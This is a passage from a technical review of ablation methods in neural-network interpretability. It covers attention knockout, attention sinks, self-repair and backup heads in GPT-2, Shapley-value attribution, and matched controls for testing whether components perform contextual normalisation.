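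Both methods involve a new network, which may normalise differently from the original. To study the original, an experimenter can leave its blocks in place and swap the means and standard deviations between matched contexts, as with the divisors in the previous section. This tests the shared statistics without changing the convolutions. The swapped statistics no longer match the activations they normalise, so the usual checks for off-distribution states apply.

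The disagreement should also shrink when labels switch often, because the summary then carries little information. On simulated genomes with 0.29 switches per sequence, enlarging the receptive field helped 8.3 times as much without the path as with it. With 9.9 switches per sequence, it helped only 1.3 times as much. If every sequence contained equal numbers of the two labels, the proportion would carry no information.

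The direction of the effect is much better established than its size. All these results come from one author and use three seeds per condition, and the real data came from a single chromosome and one pair of populations. The ratio of 16.1 is particularly uncertain because its denominator, the loss from retraining on real haplotypes, was only 0.0181, with a standard deviation of 0.0105 across seeds.

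Pooling the normalising statistics raised the accuracy of a transformer trained on the synthetic task by at most 0.0025 over per-position statistics, because attention already supplied the context. Attention, however, contains its own normalisation over positions.

### Blocking attention before or after the softmax

An attention head's softmax divides the exponential of each token's score by the sum of all the exponentials, which is the head's normalisation pool. The resulting weights add up to 1. The head uses them to output a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors, which hold the information it can pass on.

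Suppose the attention weights on three tokens are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. To block the first token before the softmax, an experimenter sets its score to minus infinity, so its exponential is zero. The other two weights then become 0.75 and 0.25. If the experimenter instead sets the first weight to zero after the softmax, the others stay at 0.3 and 0.1 and the total falls to 0.4. Setting the first token's value vector to zero has the same effect on the head's output as setting its weight to zero after the softmax.

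Both cuts remove the information in the first token's value vector, but only the cut before the softmax takes the token out of the pool. That cut tests how the head would behave if the token were invisible, while the cut after the softmax tests what the token's value contributes at the original weights. The important quantity for contextual normalisation is the weight on the second token, which rises from 0.3 to 0.75 when the first token leaves the pool, a context effect of ln(0.75/0.3) = 0.92. Zeroing the first token's weight after the softmax leaves the second at 0.3, so an experimenter who used only this cut would miss the normalisation. The difference between the two cuts isolates the token's contribution to the pool.

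Either cut can do more damage, depending on the values:

| Values of the three tokens | Intact output | Blocked before the softmax | Zeroed after the softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, give the general rule. Let M be the total weight on the tokens that remain, μ_S the weighted average of their values, and μ_T that of the removed tokens. The intact output minus the altered one is

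- zeroed after the softmax: (1 − M) μ_T
- blocked before the softmax: (1 − M) (μ_T − μ_S)

Blocking therefore does little harm when the removed and remaining tokens have similar values, and zeroing does little harm when the removed values are close to zero.

Mudarisov and colleagues tested nine language models by keeping only the largest attention weights at every head and setting the others to zero. They then rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1, which for a single head is the same as blocking the other tokens before the softmax. Rescaling could substantially reduce the number of tokens needed to keep the loss close to the intact model's, though the benefit varied by model. Part of the damage from zeroing therefore came from the lower total weight rather than the missing tokens' information.

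Researchers often call the cut before the softmax "attention knockout". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) used it to find which connections between tokens matter when a model recalls a fact. According to the paper, blocking a connection in one layer does not remove information that passed between the tokens in earlier layers. *Back to the Question* (2026) applied the cut to a band of layers to stop text tokens from attending to distracting images. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) adds two checks of the code: the attention weights in every head should sum to 1, and replacing a layer's activations with their own values should change nothing.

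The rescaling can make a knockout hard to interpret. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested 21 language models on multiple-choice questions about a passage. When the answer options were blocked from attending to the passage, average accuracy fell from 69.3 to 42.5 per cent. Ok and Lee take this as evidence that the options need access to the passage. But when they placed the options before the passage, where the options cannot attend to it either, accuracy was 54.5 per cent, about the same as with no passage at all. The knockout therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 points more than losing the passage would explain. The larger weights on the remaining tokens may account for some of this difference, and repeating the test with the knockout applied after the softmax would help to check.

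Attention sinks can also mislead an experimenter. A sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large weight but has a small value, like the first token in the table's second row. Blocking a sink before the softmax amplifies all the other tokens, so the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the sink carried important information. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) attributes sinks to the softmax's requirement that the weights sum to 1. On a task built around a trigger token, a small softmax model put nearly all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger's. A version with ReLU attention, which does not normalise the weights, was about as accurate but had no sink.

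Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, made both cuts on the start-of-input token in π₀.₅, a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. This token received more attention than the image or language tokens in 12 of 18 layers, and its value vector was smaller than theirs.

| Intervention on the start token | Median change in the actions | Successes out of 250 |
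|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 107 |
| Blocked before the softmax | 0.036 | 116 |
| Value set to zero | 0.238 | 140 |
| Value taken from another scene | 0.003 | 107 |

The simple account of a sink predicts the opposite order, with zeroing almost harmless and blocking disruptive. A small value can still matter when its weight is large, and here it acts almost as a constant, much as the massive activations did under zero and mean ablation. Zheng and colleagues leave open why removing that constant improves the robot's performance. The improvement was 13.2 percentage points in this run but 6.0 in a second, and they report it for one trained version of the model. Even so, a high weight and a small value were not enough to predict which ablation would have the larger effect.

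Some networks do not have this problem because their attention weights do not have to sum to 1. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes one design that replaces the softmax with a sigmoid applied to each score separately. Blocking one token in this design leaves the other weights unchanged, so the two cuts give the same result.

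## When other parts compensate or share the work

Blocking a token before the softmax raises the attention weights on the remaining tokens. Removing a component can similarly change what other components do, or a second component may already have been doing the same job. In either case, the context effect may persist even though the removed component helped produce it, so a null result from a single ablation does not rule out that component's involvement.

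### Two pools for one divisor

Give the toy network two pool units, P1 and P2, each equal to the context c, and let the larger one set the divisor:

R = G x / (1 + max(P1, P2))

With G = 1 and x = 4, the intact responses are 2 and 1, as before. The interaction I is again the intact context effect minus the ablated one.

| Ablation | R at c = 1 | R at c = 3 | Ratio | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
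| P1 set to zero | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| P1 set to its mean (2) | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.41 |
| P1 swapped between contexts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Both set to zero | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.69 |

Zeroing either unit changes nothing, because the other still supplies c. Replacing a unit's value with its mean of 2 weakens the context effect, because 2 is larger than the surviving unit's value at c = 1 and so sets the divisor there. Whether the redundancy hides the component therefore depends on the replacement value. Optimal ablation would hide it as well as zeroing does, since any constant up to 1 leaves both responses unchanged.

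A different network can produce the same results with a backup that is normally inactive. Let the pool be P1 + P2, where P1 equals c and P2 is c − P1 or zero, whichever is larger. P2 is zero in the intact network and rises to c when the experimenter zeroes P1, so the responses stay at 2 and 1. This is self-repair, in which the remaining components offset an ablation by changing their outputs within the same forward pass. It involves no learning, unlike an animal's recovery over days.

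Replacing P1 alone, with any value, cannot distinguish the two networks, because the pool equals the larger of P1 and c in both. The experimenter can tell them apart by zeroing P1 while freezing P2 at its value from the intact run. The responses then stay the same in the first network, where P2 is frozen at c, but both rise to 4 in the second, where P2 is frozen at zero.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

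In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. They mainly studied factual recall. An ablation typically affected only a few later layers. The effect also occurred in models trained without dropout, so it does not depend on training a network to work with parts missing.

The best-documented backups are individual attention heads in GPT-2 Small. In 2022, Wang and colleagues analysed how this model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads, called name movers, help write "Mary" to the output. When the experimenter removes these three, eight backup name movers take over.

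Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backups contribute to the logit difference between the correct name and the other one. Removing the three name movers lowered this difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well lowered the difference by 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

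To test whether the rise in the backups' activity caused the recovery, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is stronger evidence of self-repair than the rise alone, since a component can become more active without helping the output. The drop was only about half the rise in the backups' direct contribution, possibly because parts later in the network compensated for the frozen backups.

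### Finding a backup by removing the primary first

Gong and colleagues prove that a silent backup, which takes over only after another component is removed, can look the same in the intact network as an irrelevant component, with identical activations, gradients and single-ablation effects. No ranking based on those measurements can tell the two apart.

Their method, conditional co-ablation, needs a known primary set, such as the three name movers. For every other head, they measure the effect of ablating it twice, once with the primary set present and once with the set removed. The score is the growth in that effect:

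growth = effect with the primary set removed − effect with the primary set present

Gong and colleagues measure an effect as the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. This measure ignores any change that shifts all the logits equally. Because the second term is subtracted, a head that matters equally in both states scores zero. They also show that the change in a head's effect is the sum of all its interactions with the primary set, including those that involve several members at once, so the experimenter does not have to test each combination.

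They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a documented backup above another head, where 0.5 is chance:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect size after removal of the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect | 0.941 |
| Growth in effect, normalisation scale frozen | 0.983 |

As a control, the team searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. Removing the 16 best-matching sets instead of the name movers gave an average score of 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads, not to damage in general.

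The score of 0.941 is high partly because researchers originally identified the backups by a similar change in their direct contribution. The freezing test is more independent. Freezing the eight heads with the largest growth lowered the logit difference by 0.90, more than freezing the documented backups did, while freezing random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a large spread. The method works less well beyond this circuit. Growth agreed with the repair measured by freezing in 11 of 12 tests on four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

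For contextual normalisation, the general measure of effect can be replaced with *I*. In both two-pool networks, ablating P2 gives *I* = 0 when P1 is present. When P1 is already zeroed, ablating P2 lowers the context effect from 0.69 to 0, so the effect of ablating P2 grows by 0.69. With 280 inputs, testing GPT-2's remaining 141 heads against a primary set of three takes about 80,000 forward passes. Testing every pair of its 144 heads would take 2.9 million.

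### Repair on ordinary text

Studies of one task cannot show how common self-repair is. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it on general text, using a million tokens for most of their models. They replaced one attention head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's own contribution to that logit:

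self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

DE is the head's direct effect, calculated with the intact normalisation scale. If the head's direct effect is 0.5 and ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda averaged the result of ablating each head over the 2 per cent of tokens where that head's direct effect was largest. In several families of models, other parts of the model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so that the ablation improved the prediction. An experimenter therefore cannot correct a measured effect by assuming a fixed rate of compensation.

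Some of the repair came from neurons that had partly cancelled the ablated head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired most made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases they examined. The neurons differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16 per cent of the tokens, so removing a fixed set of neurons would not prevent this kind of repair.

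Rushing and Nanda suggest that layers may successively improve a guess at the next token. If an earlier head fails to do a job, the signal that the job needs doing remains in the residual stream, and a later head can respond to it. They supported this explanation by giving the backup name movers the stream that the name movers normally read, which made the backups begin to copy names. However, they observed that induction heads don't seem to be repaired, so the explanation may not apply to all heads.

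### A changed scale that looks like compensation

A logit can partly recover even if no later component responds to the ablation, because removing a head can reduce the final normalisation layer's divisor, as removing an entropy neuron does. For a head followed only by that layer, Rushing and Nanda derive

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation. Take a logit of 10 and a head that contributes 0.5, and let the ablation reduce the divisor so that S/S′ = 1.02. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 and the apparent self-repair is 0.19. A 2 per cent change in scale has hidden 38 per cent of the head's contribution, because it acts on the whole logit and the head supplied only a small part of it.

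The Pythia models allow a direct test. Their attention and feedforward blocks run in parallel within each layer, so only the final normalisation layer comes after a head in the last layer, and it must cause any repair. For one such head in Pythia-160M, chosen because it shows the effect well, the divisor shrank on 91 per cent of the selected tokens under resampling, 99 per cent under mean ablation and 100 per cent under zero ablation. This is probably because heads often write in directions that other components have already written in. Removing such a head's output shortens the stream, and an unrelated replacement doesn't restore its length.

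Rushing and Nanda estimate the normalisation layer's share at about 30 per cent, but describe this figure in two ways. Their calculation divides the layer's repair by the head's direct effect, whereas their summary calls it a fraction of the self-repair. These can differ widely: if the head's direct effect is 0.5, the total repair is 0.3 and the layer's part of it is 0.15, the layer's share is 30 per cent of the direct effect but 50 per cent of the repair. They also limited each token's value to between 0 and 100 per cent, which turns negative values into zeros and can raise the average. They recommend treating the number as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement.

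Freezing the scale removes this source of apparent repair, but it also hides any influence the head has on the context effect through the divisor. That influence is irrelevant to a hypothesis about what the head writes into the logits, but it is the effect to measure if the hypothesis is about normalisation.

Experimenters usually run the ablation twice, once with the scale free to change and once with it frozen. Adding a third run can separate rescaling from repair by other components. In this run, the later heads and feedforward blocks keep their outputs from the intact model, but the scales can change. Comparing the free run with the frozen run shows the influence of the scales, and comparing the free run with the third run shows the influence of the other components. The two influences are not necessarily additive, because a component that responds to the ablation may also change a scale.

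### Sharing the effect between components

When several components share a job, an experimenter can use the Shapley value, from game theory, to quantify each one's contribution. The experimenter ablates all the components, then restores them one at a time in a random order. A component's Shapley value is the average rise in the outcome when it is restored, over all possible orders.

When the outcome is the context effect in the two-pool network with the maximum, restoring whichever unit comes first raises the effect from 0 to 0.69, and restoring the other adds nothing. Each unit comes first in half the orders, so each has a value of 0.35. Single zero ablations give 0 for each unit, which does not account for the total of 0.69. Replacing the units by their means also gives 0.35 each, but the first unit restored then adds 0.29 and the second adds 0.41.

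The Shapley values do not show whether the units duplicate or complement each other. To find out, the experimenter can take their joint contribution and subtract what each contributes while the other is ablated. With zero ablation the result is 0.69 − 0.69 − 0.69 = −0.69, which indicates redundancy. With mean ablation it is 0.69 − 0.29 − 0.29 = 0.12, which would suggest a slight synergy. The choice of replacement value can therefore reverse a conclusion about how two components interact, even if it does not change their Shapley values.

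An earlier method fits contributions to a limited number of multiple lesions. In 2000, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?*, proposed the model

performance = f(sum of the contributions of the intact neurons)

where f is a smooth curve that never falls. The algorithm starts with random contributions, fits the curve to the measured performances, adjusts the contributions to reduce the error, and repeats the last two steps.

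They tested the algorithm on a ten-neuron network they had built by hand to include redundancy and feedback. Single lesions missed three neurons with redundant roles, while the correlation between activity and performance picked out a neuron that had no influence. The algorithm identified the important neurons from 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of lesions. Its predictions for 230 test combinations had a correlation of 0.998 with actual performance.

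The single curve limits what this model can represent. Suppose a network needs at least one of neurons A and B, and at least one of C and D. It still works after losing A and C, or B and D, but fails after losing A and B, or C and D. No set of contributions can predict all four results, because the sums left in the two failing cases have the same average as the sums left in the two working cases. Studying a network with several separate backups therefore requires a more flexible model or direct tests of the combinations.

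Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, used Shapley values to study a network with a different kind of interaction. An evolutionary algorithm had produced a 19-neuron network, with fully known wiring, that played the video game Space Invaders. Its average score was 337, compared with 148 for random play. The researchers silenced each neuron and each connection separately, then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders.

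Silencing neuron 0 hardly affected the score, but cutting its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. This seems paradoxical, because silencing the neuron removes that connection too. Neuron 0 ranked first by Shapley value, and an excitatory connection to it from input neuron −4 had a negative value.

The paradox arises because neuron 0, which represents taking no action, inhibits itself. Without this inhibition, input from neuron −4 drives neuron 0 so strongly that the player stops acting. Cutting that input as well restores the score. Neuroscientists call such a recovery after a second lesion the Sprague effect. A normalisation pool could also produce it, because removing a divisor inflates a signal, and removing the source of that signal then undoes the damage.

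The study shows clearly that single lesions can miss an important interaction. Its evidence that neuron 0 is the network's most important neuron is weaker, since the network plays about as well without it. The Shapley value averages over many heavily damaged networks, in which a neuron may matter more than it does in the intact one. This is a particular problem for contextual normalisation, because a ratio of responses becomes meaningless once lesions have removed most of the drive.

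Limiting the method to a shortlist also reduces computation. With 280 inputs, sampling 1,000 orders for all of GPT-2's heads would take about 40 million forward passes. An exact calculation for ten heads needs 1,024 combinations per input, or about 287,000 passes in total, and leaves the rest of the network intact.

### Why swapping and removal can disagree

Replacing a component's value with its value from another input may change a network's answer even when removing the component does not. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that this can happen without any self-repair. In the theory, several components each add a contribution to a score, and the sign of the score determines the answer. Swapping changes the score by the difference between a component's contributions on the two inputs, while removal subtracts its contribution on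 the current input. The size of one change does not limit the size of the other, so a swap can flip the sign when removal does not.

Suppose two components each contribute 1 to a score on input A and −0.5 on input B, and the sign of the total determines the answer. The total is 2 on A and −1 on B. During a run on B, replacing one component's value with its value on A gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which changes the answer. Removing that component instead gives −0.5, which leaves the answer the same. Replacing either component's value is therefore sufficient to change the answer on B, even though neither component is necessary for the original answer.

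Swapping and removal give different results because they put different values in the component's place. They also act on different parts of the network, since Khemais removes directions from a component's output weights, whereas a swap replaces activations. This does not cause the disagreement, because Khemais proves that, for a single component, deleting the same directions from its weights or from its activation has identical effects on the rest of the network.

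In the two-pool network with the maximum, the result also depends on the direction of the swap. Giving one unit its c = 3 value during a run at c = 1 lowers the response from 2 to 1, as a real change of context would. Giving the unit its c = 1 value during a run at c = 3 doesn't change the response, because the other unit still supplies 3. An experimenter who tried only the second swap would miss the unit.

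The paper's collapse theorem describes what happens when a removal destroys a network's ability to apply different rules to two inputs. Let a positive score select the rule for A and a negative score the rule for B, and let the intact scores be 3 on A and −1 on B. The removal brings both scores to their average, 1, if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Nothing that remains distinguishes the two inputs.
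- The amounts subtracted from the two scores add up to zero.

Here the removal has to subtract 2 from A's score of 3 and add 2 to B's score of −1. Both scores become 1, so the network applies A's rule to both inputs and its error on B is predictable. If the removal subtracts 4 from A's score and leaves B's unchanged, both scores become −1 and B's rule survives. Replacing the components by their mean over the two inputs always changes the two scores by equal and opposite amounts, because it removes only the components' deviations from that mean. Zero ablation also removes their average level, which can change which rule survives.

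Khemais tested the theory on small transformers trained to look up a value by its key. A marker showed whether the query contained the true key or a disguised one. In one network, ablating a single attention head made the network treat 93 per cent of the true keys as disguised. Ablating the same layer's feedforward block as well made it treat 98 per cent of the disguised keys as true instead. After each ablation, the network still answered at least 96 per cent of the other kind of query correctly.

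In another network trained on the same task, a swap at one feedforward block changed the answer in 85 per cent of cases, but the network still answered 57 per cent of the affected kind of query correctly after that block was ablated. The two methods disagree here, as predicted.

The collapse theorem applied less often. Across 39 ablations in five networks, its two conditions held closely enough to guarantee a collapse for only 10 per cent of the input pairs, although 44.5 per cent did collapse. The guarantee is rare because departures from the conditions must be small compared with the average of the two scores, which is already small because one score is positive and the other negative. The theory also assumes that the remaining contributions stay fixed, but removing a head changes the input to the next normalisation layer and so changes what the following feedforward block contributes.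 The larger this kind of interaction was, the less accurately the theory predicted the ablated networks' answers (rank correlation −0.83). Division breaks the same assumption, so the theorem cannot predict the size of a context effect after an ablation. It does explain why an experimenter should record which context's response survives, as well as whether the two responses have become equal.

### Removing every combination of unimportant parts

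Removing components only one at a time can make redundant ones look unimportant, and removing them only together can do the same for components whose effects cancel. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring that the output be preserved when any combination of the parts labelled unimportant is fully or partially removed. By this standard, at least one unit in the two-pool network must count as important, because removing both changes the response.

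Bushnaq and colleagues applied this standard to the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces, each reading one direction in the activations and writing another. A second network learned to predict which pieces matter at each token. During training, they removed random combinations of the other pieces, and they also used gradient ascent to search for the combinations whose removal would do the most damage.

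About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token. With random removals, its loss was 2.84, compared with 2.71 for the original. This gap is larger than it looks, because the original model reached a loss of 2.84 after only 27 per cent of its training.

A search by gradient ascent found combinations of the decomposition's supposedly unimportant pieces that change the output drastically. The divergence between the altered and original predictions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such searches may be too strict a requirement, because a search can combine many tiny, irrelevant influences into a large one. They suggest requiring robustness to the removals that an experimenter would realistically make, but do not know how much robustness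 is enough.

An experimenter can use the same idea without decomposing any weights. Suppose ablating each of 100 heads alone has no effect, but two of them compensate for each other. A random half of the heads includes both with a probability of about one quarter, so 11 such selections have a 95 per cent chance of including the pair at least once. But removing 50 heads may destroy the response. Selections of about ten heads are less disruptive but include the pair only about once in a hundred times, so reaching the same 95 per cent chance takes roughly 300 selections. With 280 inputs, that is about 84,000 forward passes, compared with 1.4 million for testing every pair. If removing one selection changes I, the experimenter can remove smaller parts of it to find the heads responsible.

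## Checking that the result is not an artefact

An ablation can change the interaction I even if the targeted component does not normalise. The code may have removed something else, the component may have ranked first by chance, or the ablation may have damaged the network in general. Checks for these errors range from a few seconds of computing to building a new network, so it makes sense to run the quick ones first.

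### An audit of head ablation in GPT-2

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited and corrected an existing program for removing attention heads from GPT-2 Small, then repeated the analysis with controls. Huang generated 200 sequences, each made of four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, so the correct next word was the fourth. Huang then set one head at a time to zero and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct word fell, in nats (natural-log units).

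Each of the 12 heads in a layer outputs 64 numbers per token. The attention block joins them into a list of 768 and multiplies the list by an output matrix, which mixes all the heads. The original program zeroed 64 numbers after this multiplication instead of before it, so it did not remove a head. Suppose two heads output 1 and 2, and the matrix turns them into their sum and difference, 3 and −1. Removing the first head before the multiplication gives 2 and −2. Zeroing the first number afterwards gives 0 and −1. The block would otherwise produce this result only if the heads output −0.5 and 0.5, so the zeroing in effect changes both heads and removes neither.

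Across all 144 heads, the effects measured with the two methods were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. An experimenter using the original program would therefore have picked the wrong heads.

Accuracy was a poor measure on both of Huang's tasks. On the comparison task, which was adding two numbers between 1 and 20, GPT-2 Small scored 0 per cent, so no ablation could lower its score. On the copying task it scored 99.5 per cent, but its average log-probability for the correct word was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.44. A fall of 0.41 nats would reduce this to 0.29, but the correct word could still be the model's first choice, leaving accuracy unchanged.

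Huang selected the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying sequences, then measured their effects on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average. The average was 0.029 nats for 1,000 random sets of five heads, and 0.051 nats for 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set. No set in either group had an average effect as large as that of the selected heads.

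The selected heads also mattered for addition. Removing one lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by about 0.27 nats. The effect on copying was only 0.139 nats larger, and 7.8 per cent of random sets of heads would be expected to show a difference at least that large (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 examples per task, the difference fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, it was 0.492 nats and clearly significant. Addition is also a weak comparison task for these models, because they cannot do it even with no heads removed.

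Huang concludes only that removing these heads has a replicable effect, larger than that of removing matched controls, and not that the heads perform the copying. The heads' positions support this caution, because three of the five are in the first layer and so cannot be induction heads, which rely on a head in an earlier layer.

### Checking what the code removed

Testing the ablation code takes only a few forward passes and prevents an experimenter from attributing the effect of a different intervention to a component. Huang's tests confirm that the ablation zeroes the chosen head's numbers and leaves all others unchanged, and that switching the ablation off restores the original output exactly.

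If the code subtracts a neuron's contribution after a normalisation layer has computed its divisor, it accidentally freezes the scale at its pre-ablation value. Printing the divisor before and after the ablation reveals the error, because the divisor will not have changed.

### Matched controls

Without controls, a researcher could conclude that a component is special when removing any similar one would have had the same effect. The controls need to match the components being tested in every property that could explain the effect without normalisation, including their number, type, layer and output size.

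Huang calculated the control values by averaging the effects of single heads, which took no extra forward passes. This shortcut does not work for a claim about removing several heads together, so the experimenter has to ablate each control set too. If k of B control sets match or exceed the candidate, the p-value is (k + 1) / (B + 1), so 99 sets are enough to reach 0.01 if none do. Running 99 sets on 280 inputs takes about 28,000 forward passes.

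Measuring the selected heads on new inputs guards against chance findings. It made little difference in the audit, where the rankings from the two halves of Huang's data had a rank correlation of 0.974, but it matters more when I is small compared with its variation between targets. Both halves came from the same generator, so their agreement is not evidence that the heads matter for other kinds of text.

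Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, added a control for the size of the change to the activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned set. With it, they found the features that were active both when a language model answered directly and when it wrote out its reasoning first. They then subtracted these shared features from the residual stream and measured how far the answer's probability fell. As controls, they removed the same number of random features and, separately, features whose removal changed the stream by a vector of the same length. Across five models and four sets of questions, removing the control features had almost no effect compared with removing the shared ones.

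Two further comparisons tested the choice of features. Removing additional features as well as the shared ones hardly increased the effect, which suggests that no important features had been left out. Removing the same number of the most active features had a slightly larger effect than removing the shared ones. The two sets may largely overlap, so it is unclear how much it matters that a feature is shared, beyond being strongly active.

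The control ablation needs to remove an output of the same size, because removing any large component changes the next layer's divisor. The studies of entropy neurons lacked this control. However, a control of the right size can change I in the opposite direction. Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and two neurons add to it at right angles to the stream and to each other. The first adds 0 in context 1 and 12 in context 2, and the second adds 12 in both. The stream's length is then 13 in context 1 and 17.7 in context 2, which gives a context effect of 0.31. Removing the first neuron eliminates the effect, so I is 0.31. Removing the second leaves lengths of 5 and 13 and raises the effect to 0.96, so I is −0.65. The absolute value of I would rank the second neuron higher, although its output is the same in both contexts. The comparison should therefore use signed values.

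### Specificity and double dissociation

Ablating a component can do more damage than ablating matched controls because the network needs that component for almost everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested whether this is true of circuits, the sets of components that a search method identifies as responsible for a task. It used five language models, each with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, choosing between two names, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of science questions.

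For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers kept the 10 per cent of components with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components they kept for at least half of its examples. They set the circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. They did this once with attention heads and feedforward blocks as the components, and once with single feedforward neurons.

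The study measures specificity as the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average it loses when the other tasks' circuits are removed. It calculates the attribution scores in two ways. EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching, averages the gradient along the path between two inputs, and RelP uses a modified gradient.

| | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
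|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit found in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation (points) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

The circuits of heads and blocks were consistent across examples, but only the comparison between tasks revealed that they were hardly specific to their tasks. The EAP-IG circuits of heads and blocks would have passed a matched control, because removing one reduced accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size and composition, and the difference averaged 56 per cent of the intact accuracy. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but inconsistent across examples.

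The replacement value made little difference to these conclusions. Across pairs of tasks, the losses under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for heads and blocks with either method, and correlations of 0.86 and 0.80 for neurons.

Part of the lack of specificity may come from removing so much at once. Gemma 2 2B has 26 feedforward blocks, and the average EAP-IG circuit for an addition example contained almost 24 of them. The model could perform few tasks without that many blocks. Also, if two ablations both reduce accuracy to chance, the gap in accuracy between them is zero even if one does more damage. The researchers also tried removing only the components in one task's circuit that were not in another's. This harmed the other tasks at least about as much as the task itself, except for addition, which lost 95 per cent of its accuracy while the others lost an average of 25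 per cent.

The attribution method influenced the circuits more than the task did. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared only 23 per cent of their combined heads and blocks, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56 per cent. RelP treats the divisor of every normalisation layer as a constant, so it cannot detect a component's influence through the divisor and is unsuitable for finding normalisers that act this way.

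Comparing tasks can be misleading for contextual normalisation, because a general normaliser rescales responses in many tasks and removing it should harm them all. The experimenter needs to distinguish rescaling a response from producing it. As in the search for subspaces, this takes one component whose removal changes only the context effect and another whose removal changes only the response to the target presented alone. General damage would be unlikely to produce this double dissociation.

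The pool's mean over contexts is a poor replacement value for this test. It is 2 in the toy network, so using it would lower the response to the target alone from 4 to 1.33. The experimenter should instead use the pool's value without a context, which is zero here.

### Restoring only the candidate

To test whether a candidate is sufficient, the experimenter can remove the context from the rest of the network, restore only the candidate's values, and check whether the context effect returns. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a general version called sub-circuit analysis, in which the experimenter ablates every connection outside the proposed circuit and checks whether the behaviour survives.

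Ablating every component except the candidate would also remove the drive, leaving no response to rescale. It is better to replace each of the other components' outputs with its average over contexts for the same target, which removes the context but keeps the target. The parts through which the candidate acts have to remain free to respond, including the divisor of any normalisation layer it acts through.

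In the toy network, restoring the complete pool brings the context effect back to 0.69. If two components each supply half of the pool, restoring only one of them gives responses of 1.6 and 1.14, a context effect of 0.34.

Restoration can also identify a component that the pool needs but that carries no context. Suppose the pool equals g × c, where c carries the context and g is a separate component that is always 1. Setting either g or c to zero completely removes the context effect. But restoring g alone, with c held at its average, does not bring back any of the effect.

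Causal scrubbing, which Geiger and colleagues also describe, goes further by replacing values inside the circuit with values from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. For the pool, these inputs have the same context but a different target. If the toy network runs on x = 4 at c = 1, giving the pool its value from a run on x = 8 at c = 1 leaves the response at 2, but giving the output its value from the x = 8 run would raise the response to 4.

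### Transplants and causal abstraction

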